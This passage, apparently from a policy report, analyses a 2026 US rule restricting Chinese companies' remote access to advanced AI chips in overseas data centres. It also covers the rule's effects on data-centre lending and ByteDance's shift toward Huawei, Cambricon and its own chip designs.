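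Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS says those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions".

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if their suppliers meet reporting requirements. Aolani doesn't appear to qualify, so it would need a licence for any further B200s even if it dropped ByteDance as a customer.

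### How many chips the threshold allows

The H200 has a TPP of 15,824, so up to 758 of them stay within the 12 million threshold. The B200 performs 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000 and a limit of 333 chips. Nvidia commonly sells both chips in servers of eight, so an operator would pass the threshold with its 95th H200 server or its 42nd B200 server.

| Group of chips | Combined TPP (millions) | Multiple of the threshold |
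|---|---|---|
| 12,288 Ampere GPUs in ByteDance's MegaScale test | 61 | 5 |
| About 10,000 H200s delivered to ByteDance in China | 158 | 13 |
| About 36,000 B200s planned by Aolani | 1,296 | 108 |

A cluster at the new limit could still run experiments and train smaller models, but training a leading model on it would be very slow. At the utilisation ByteDance reached in the MegaScale test, such a cluster would take about nine days to finish that test's 1.75-day training job, while Aolani's full 36,000 chips would take about two hours. These figures are rough because newer chips may not reach the same utilisation.

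Aolani could in theory avoid the end-use licence by splitting the chips among at least 109 unlinked sites, but this would make the chips much less useful for training a large model. Splitting is more realistic for inference, because one site can answer a user's question on its own. But a chatbot service that sends each request to whichever site has room is balancing its workload, and BIS could well treat those sites as linked.

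### The exception for recommendation systems

The licence requirement for data centres with Chinese customers does not apply to "commercial recommender systems". BIS gives online retailers and social media companies as examples, and says that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. TikTok's video feed is an obvious candidate. If it qualifies, a data centre in a country such as Japan could, without an end-use licence, supply ByteDance with far more than 12 million TPP for ranking videos.

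The exception helps less in Malaysia because it applies only to the control on Chinese customers. The separate licence requirement for the five countries depends on where the chips are going and whether the company receiving them is American, so a Malaysian operator that wanted new chips for TikTok's recommendations would still seem to need a licence for the shipment.

Recommendation is also hard to separate from other work. The same GPU can rank videos in the afternoon and train a language model overnight. ByteDance might also use one large model to analyze videos for both TikTok's feed and a chatbot, and it is debatable whether training that model would count as recommendation. BIS's summary of the exception does not specify how an operator should prove what its chips are used for, or how to count a site with mixed use.

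*美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) reports that the exception applies only under certain conditions. If these include separate hardware and regular checks, the exception will protect little beyond TikTok's feed. Under looser conditions, ByteDance could keep a large number of Nvidia chips abroad, and BIS would struggle to verify how they are used.

### The case for the rule and the objections

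The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". A Chinese company already needed a licence to obtain the chips, and it can train the same model on a rented chip as on its own. The bureau fears that such models could help China develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. Its argument that renting chips is equivalent to owning them is strong, especially for a project as large as Aolani's. The link to military use is more speculative in ByteDance's case, because the reported purpose is commercial research.

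The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had never seen other agencies write a BIS rule.

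China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). But Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data-centre operators to comply. A few days earlier, the Malaysian government had said it was considering its own law to oversee data centres and their use of powerful chips.

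The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments for Chinese customers "significant but contestable", and advises companies to assess their enforcement risk. Operators can cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions in their defence. But if the government argued that some of those deployments had needed a licence from the start, getting one now would not necessarily protect operators from penalties for the time they operated without one. Wiley, another law firm, thinks the rule narrows BIS's old position considerably but does not overturn it entirely.

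Enforcement will also be difficult because the data centres are in other countries and their chips are already there. The threat of export restrictions is serious for operators that want to expand, but much less so for those that already have enough chips. BIS has therefore also threatened governments, saying it will consider import restrictions and tighter chip controls for countries that tolerate evasion.

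### The first effects on lending

Banks reacted before BIS had announced any licensing decisions under the rule. Cloud companies borrow to buy chips and repay the loans by renting the chips out, so a lender loses its security if the chips cannot be delivered or the main customer has to leave. A $480 million loan to Aolani, which the Singapore bank DBS was arranging, had stalled by 18 November, according to Bloomberg reporting that Faisal summarises. Five lenders were discussing whether to pull out.

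Bridge is seeking a loan of up to $6.6 billion, partly for Malaysian sites that serve ByteDance. Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase added a clause that makes Bridge responsible for following US export controls and could let the banks declare a default if Bridge violates them. Dina, citing Bloomberg, reports that the wording is more specific than the usual sanctions terms and could still change.

The rule was probably not the only reason for that clause. Bloomberg's sources said the banks added it before news broke of a relationship between Megaspeed's founder and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. That news came out before the rule. The banks may have been worried about Bridge's past dealings with Megaspeed or expected new restrictions. About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders said at the time that their own firms had not changed their terms.

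The caution soon spread to other loans. By early December the lead banks had delayed syndicating the Bridge loan (selling parts of it to other lenders), according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). One bank had declined to underwrite a $372 million loan to Digital Halo, whose Malaysian site serves Alibaba. A credit fund had stepped back from a $300 million loan for chips in Thailand that Tencent was expected to use. Including the Aolani loan, the four deals total about $7.8 billion, although Bloomberg had not reported any of them as cancelled by 25 November.

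A lawyer at Reed Smith told Reuters that some lenders may now refuse to release money for chips until the borrower has a US licence (AsiaOne, *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny*, 2026). Operators may in turn ask customers to identify who will use the computing power. If an operator loses a major tenant, it still has to pay for reserved power, construction and interest.

Borrowers in the Asia-Pacific region raised $36.9 billion for data centres between the start of 2026 and 2 December, 45% more than in 2025. Most of that borrowing came before the rule, so the total is weak evidence of the rule's effect. Bankers in Singapore expect GPU financing in Southeast Asia to slow for six to twelve months, well beyond the February deadline for existing services.

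## Huawei, other Chinese suppliers and ByteDance's own chip

In 2024 ByteDance ordered more than 100,000 Ascend 910B chips from Huawei, whose Ascend accelerators are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. It had received fewer than 30,000 by July. These figures come from three unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, according to Quartz. They also said ByteDance planned to use the chips to train a new model less powerful than its existing Doubao model.

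A ByteDance spokesperson told Quartz that "the entire premise here is wrong". According to The Decoder's *ByteDance reportedly trains new AI model on Huawei chips instead of Nvidia* (2024), the company denied planning a new model. The denial may also have covered the order, but ByteDance gave no figures of its own. Capital Brief, citing the Reuters story, adds that ByteDance was already using the 910B for less demanding inference and that the shortage had kept it from setting a date for the new model.

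### Why Chinese chips are scarce

The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs. ByteDance's order alone was equal to about a fifth of that.

The main limit is manufacturing, because export controls stop SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines. It has to form the finest patterns in several passes on older equipment, which takes longer and tends to produce more defects. Huawei used fewer of the processor cores on the 910B than on the original 910. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes this to poor yields or scarce capacity on SMIC's 7-nanometre process. Switching off faulty cores lets a manufacturer sell chips it would otherwise throw away.

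Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon inside the chips) from Taiwan's TSMC, in violation of export controls, according to SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's 2025 shipments at 805,000 chips, including 653,000 910Cs, which have two dies each. The two years' shipments would have needed roughly 2 million dies, so the TSMC stock could in principle have covered all of them. Past shipments therefore overstate what SMIC could make by itself.

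Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the US company Micron make most of it, and BIS has restricted its export to China since December 2024. Huawei has developed its own version, and ByteDance is investing in the technology in-house and through stakes in start-ups, according to The American Bazaar.

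Packaging substrates, the boards that connect a chip to the rest of the server, are also scarce. Wang (2026), in *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage*, cites a report that ByteDance is preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year on them by 2030. That seems very high for one component, since the company's entire capital budget for 2026 was just over 200 billion yuan as of May.

### Orders in 2025 and 2026

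TechNode (2025) reported in December that ByteDance had bought almost no Huawei Ascend chips that year but planned to spend more than 40 billion yuan ($5.6 billion) on them in 2026. Huawei was then about to start delivering the first batch.

ByteDance found Huawei's newer chip, the Ascend 950PR, more attractive than its predecessors. Huawei sent out samples in January 2026, and by March ByteDance was planning orders, partly because the chip works better with software written for Nvidia chips, according to Capacity's *Huawei AI chip gains orders from ByteDance and Alibaba* (2026). In late April the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V4 model, which runs on Huawei's chips, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent approached Huawei about new orders. Reuters reported that Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 of the 950PR chips in 2026, mostly in the second half, and that this would fall short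 of demand.

ByteDance's second Chinese supplier is Cambricon, a specialist in AI chips. ByteDance pre-ordered about 200,000 of its Siyuan 590 chips, according to a report by the Chinese magazine Caixin cited by Tom's Hardware. That is well above Cambricon's estimated shipments of 116,000 to all customers in 2025. Cambricon aims to ship 500,000 in 2026. One customer, which Chinese media identify as ByteDance, accounted for about 80% of Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025. Even if that share had held all year, ByteDance's purchases would have been about 5.2 billion yuan, or 6% of what it reportedly spent on Nvidia chips.

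By June 2026 ByteDance was also considering smaller chipmakers. It reportedly planned to buy at least 50,000 inference chips from Shanghai-based Iluvatar CoreX (Chen, 2026, *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*). Analysts quoted in *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance's AI billions?* (Liu, 2026) thought Iluvatar had the best chance among second-tier companies of winning ByteDance's business.

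These figures make it hard to work out the split between Chinese and foreign chips. The 40 billion yuan for Huawei would be nearly half of the 85 billion that ByteDance set aside for all AI processors in its preliminary 2026 plan, but at most a fifth of the capital budget reported in May.

For 2027, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are moving part of their Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story of 2 December. Tencent may move as much as half. ByteDance has not decided how much to move, but it plans to spend more on its own chips while still buying from Huawei and Cambricon.

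Nvidia's position in China as a whole has already weakened. It had 55% of the AI server market in 2025, while all Chinese suppliers together had 41%, according to data from the research firm IDC cited in eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China* (2026). For 2026, the brokerage Bernstein forecast more than 50% for Huawei and about 8% for Nvidia, according to Huxiu's *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货* (2026).

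### How the Ascend 950PR compares with Nvidia's chips

Reuters describes the 950PR as significantly better than the H20 but behind the H200. The specifications Huawei announced in September 2025 support this for arithmetic, but not for memory speed:

| | Ascend 950PR | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 1,000 | 296 | 1,978 |
| TPP | 8,000 | 2,368 | 15,824 |
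| Memory speed (GB/s) | 1,600 | 4,100 | 4,800 |
| Memory size (GB) | 128 | 96 | 141 |

The 950PR has 3.4 times the computing power of the H20 and about half that of the H200. Together, the 750,000 planned chips would have roughly as much computing power as 380,000 H200s. But the 950PR's memory is only about 40% as fast as the H20's.

The 950PR's strengths are therefore almost the opposite of the H20's. With 8-bit parameters, the 950PR needs a batch of about 312 tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy, while the H20 needs 36 and the H200 about 206. The 950PR should be good at processing long prompts and ranking videos, the jobs Huawei designed it for (PR stands for "prefill and recommendation"). An H20 could be faster at generating a chatbot's answer token by token.

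The 950PR can reduce this weakness by calculating with 4-bit numbers, which halve the data it must read for each parameter compared with 8-bit numbers, though engineers have to check that the model still gives good answers. Huawei also announced the 950DT, a related chip for generating text and training, with a memory speed of 4,000 gigabytes per second.

### What switching takes

Most AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Developers usually write a model in a general framework, which calls small programs called operators or kernels to do the matrix multiplications, attention and other steps. Engineers have tuned these operators to Nvidia's hardware over many years. Huawei's equivalent of CUDA is CANN, and eWeek notes that developers must rewrite and optimise code to use it.

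An operator may run on the new chip immediately but leave most of the chip's computing power unused. The fastest versions depend on details such as how much data fits in the chip's small internal memory and how the chip can fetch the next piece of data while working on the current one. ByteDance's MegaScale system gained much of its advantage from this kind of tuning, which ByteDance would have to redo for Ascend.

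DeepSeek has done some of this work in public. On 30 September 2026 it released programming tools, a library of operators and a library for communication between Ascend chips, all counterparts to tools it had already released for Nvidia chips, according to Huxiu. In November it added attention operators for the Ascend 950. One of them reached up to 98.5% of the chip's theoretical maximum while processing prompts, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts*. That figure is a peak for a single operation, and a whole model would run less efficiently. ByteDance can use the open code but still has to adapt operators specific to its own models.

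Buyers can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. DeepSeek and Huawei are working on a system that joins 128 Ascend 950s. If it used the 950PR, the system would have the arithmetic capacity of about 65 H200s. To match the roughly 10,000 H200s it received in China, ByteDance would need about 20,000 950PRs. The 950PRs would take up more space and probably use more power, and a training job would have more parts that could fail.

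### Why inference moves first

A company can move inference to new chips gradually. One copy of a finished model fits on a few chips or a single linked system, so engineers can send 1% of users' requests to a copy on the new chips, compare its answers and speed with those of a copy on Nvidia chips, and then send more. If a chip fails, another copy can take over. Engineers only need to optimise the operators that the finished model uses.

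Training requires thousands of chips to work in sync for weeks. It needs extra operators to calculate how each parameter should change, and researchers often change the model's design, so the optimisation work starts again. Small numerical errors can also build up and ruin a long run. Huxiu points out that even after a Chinese chip enters mass production, it takes time to make 10,000 of them work together reliably.

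Demand also favours inference, much of which does not need the best chips. The American Bazaar reports that ByteDance's Doubao handled more than 50 trillion tokens a day in December 2025, up from 4 trillion a year earlier.

Yicai Global's *ByteDance Is in Talks to Buy Iluvatar AI Chips, Sources Say* describes Ascend as ByteDance's platform for large-scale training, Cambricon as a supplier for more demanding inference, and Iluvatar as a supplier for high-volume online services. In December 2026, Yicai Global reported that ByteDance had finished pre-training its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns from a huge body of data. Completing this stage on Chinese chips is a clear advance on 2024, when ByteDance denied the reported plan to train on Huawei's chips.

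Yicai Global does not report which chips ByteDance used, how many, or how efficiently they ran. Seed, ByteDance's AI research team, says it still lags significantly behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Access to Nvidia chips abroad still matters a lot for training. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, warned that losing it could lengthen the time between major releases from six months to more than a year, according to AsiaOne.

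### ByteDance's own chip

ByteDance set up its AI chip team in 2019 and modelled its chip design on Google's Tensor Processing Units, which Google builds for its own AI work. ByteDance wanted to run its own workloads faster and with less power. A company that serves the same few models to hundreds of millions of people can leave features it does not need out of its own chip, and it avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin.

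Most reports describe ByteDance's chip as an inference processor, but they differ on its progress and partners. Reuters reported in June 2024 that the US company Broadcom was helping to design a 5-nanometre chip for TSMC to make. In February 2026, Reuters reported that ByteDance was in talks with Samsung about manufacturing, with a target of at least 100,000 chips that year and up to 350,000 later. ByteDance called the information about its project inaccurate without elaborating.

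The performance reports also conflict. In December 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that a ByteDance processor matched the H20 at a lower cost, and put the chip unit at about 1,000 people. TechNode's *ByteDance’s AI chip chief has submitted his resignation, report says* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that the chip reached tape-out, the point at which designers send the finished design to the factory, in 2026 but performed below expectations. The earlier account may have described a target, an early test or a different version of the chip.

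By November the team was working on a successor, and the team's head, Shi Yunfeng, had resigned. ByteDance plans to spend more on its own chips in 2027, which suggests it has not given up on them, but there is no confirmed figure for how many it has put to use.

ByteDance is also looking for outside companies to design its chips. In June 2026 it was in talks with Qualcomm, the US maker of smartphone chips, about custom AI chips, according to *Qualcomm in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance* (Constantin, 2026). By October it was in advanced talks to buy custom data-centre chips from Taiwan's MediaTek, according to TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers* (2026). The deal, which was not yet final, could make ByteDance MediaTek's second-largest customer for such chips, after Google. The article gives no volume.

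Chen (2026) reports in *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* that Qualcomm is also helping with a separate ByteDance processor, a CPU due in early 2027. A CPU handles a server's general work and does not replace an AI accelerator.

### US rules on chips made abroad

TSMC and Samsung make chips with American tools and software, so BIS can control those chips even when no American company designs or manufactures them. A January 2025 rule requires manufacturers to presume that an advanced logic chip (broadly, one made on a 16-nanometre process or finer) is a restricted data-centre chip, unless its designer has approved or authorised status. Otherwise, the manufacturer needs evidence to overcome the presumption, such as confirmation from an approved packaging company that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The silicon Nvidia uses for the H20 has about 80 billion.

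In November 2026 BIS narrowed these alternatives for designers without such status. According to Morrison Foerster, whether a designer can still use one depends on its location or that of its ultimate parent's headquarters. ByteDance had moved its chip unit to Picoheart, a subsidiary in Singapore, in September 2025, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by MEXC. A test based on the parent company would make that move much less useful.

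TSMC responded by suspending some Chinese designers' advanced orders and steering those designers towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes, AsiaOne reports. Chips made on those processes would be much larger and use far more power for the same work. It isn't known whether ByteDance's orders were among those suspended.

Even a chip no faster than the H20 could need a licence under the density limit if ByteDance made it smaller to save money.

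Working with Qualcomm or MediaTek may help with the manufacturer's checks, because the designer would be an American or Taiwanese company. According to Chen's report, Qualcomm's role includes helping ByteDance secure factory capacity. But the finished chip would still need a licence for China if it exceeded the performance limits. Making the chip at SMIC would avoid dependence on TSMC and Samsung, but ByteDance would have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's scarce capacity.

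### What caused the turn to Chinese chips

Cost-cutting best explains why ByteDance started designing a chip. Its chip team dates from 2019, three years before the first US controls on AI chips. The newsletter writer leonliao compares the project with Google's and Amazon's chips, and argues that large customers have a lasting cost incentive to develop their own. Fortune (2026) reported a survey of 60 executives at Chinese companies in which 80% said infrastructure spending was over budget, mostly because of AI.

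Cost is a much weaker explanation for the Huawei orders. ByteDance bought almost no Ascend chips in 2025, when it was China's largest buyer of Nvidia chips. It would probably have bought more Ascend chips if they had been cheaper overall.

There is good evidence that Beijing pushed the company towards Huawei. Liu and Chen attribute the 2024 order to official policy in the headline of *ByteDance replaces Nvidia chips with Huawei due to government policy*. Liu reports in *Chinese Regulators Tell Local Tech Firms to Buy Fewer Nvidia Chips* that officials told ByteDance and other companies to buy fewer foreign AI chips. Beijing's restrictions also held back the H200 in 2026, when US licences were available. Sources told Feng that ByteDance was giving Chinese chips a larger share of its budget to reduce geopolitical risk and to heed Beijing's call.

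But Beijing's campaign is partly a response to American policy. The Standard's *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips The Information reports* says the campaign intensified as Washington tightened its controls. Not every purchase made under Chinese pressure is therefore evidence against the effect of US controls.

The direct evidence for the controls' influence is mostly about timing. ByteDance sped up its chip development after the 2022 rule, according to Capital Brief. In 2025, TechNode attributed the planned 40 billion yuan order to the loss of H20 supplies that April and the growth in token use. The Financial Times, as summarised by OODA Loop, reported that the H20 restriction made Chinese companies' search for alternatives more urgent, because their Nvidia stocks would last only until about early 2026.

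The 2027 budget changes are the strongest evidence that US controls can cause such a shift. They came within weeks of the November rule on remote access, which threatened ByteDance's access to chips abroad that Beijing had not stopped it from using. The companies are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule before deciding how much to move. Nvidia's halt to H200 shipments that same week may also have contributed.
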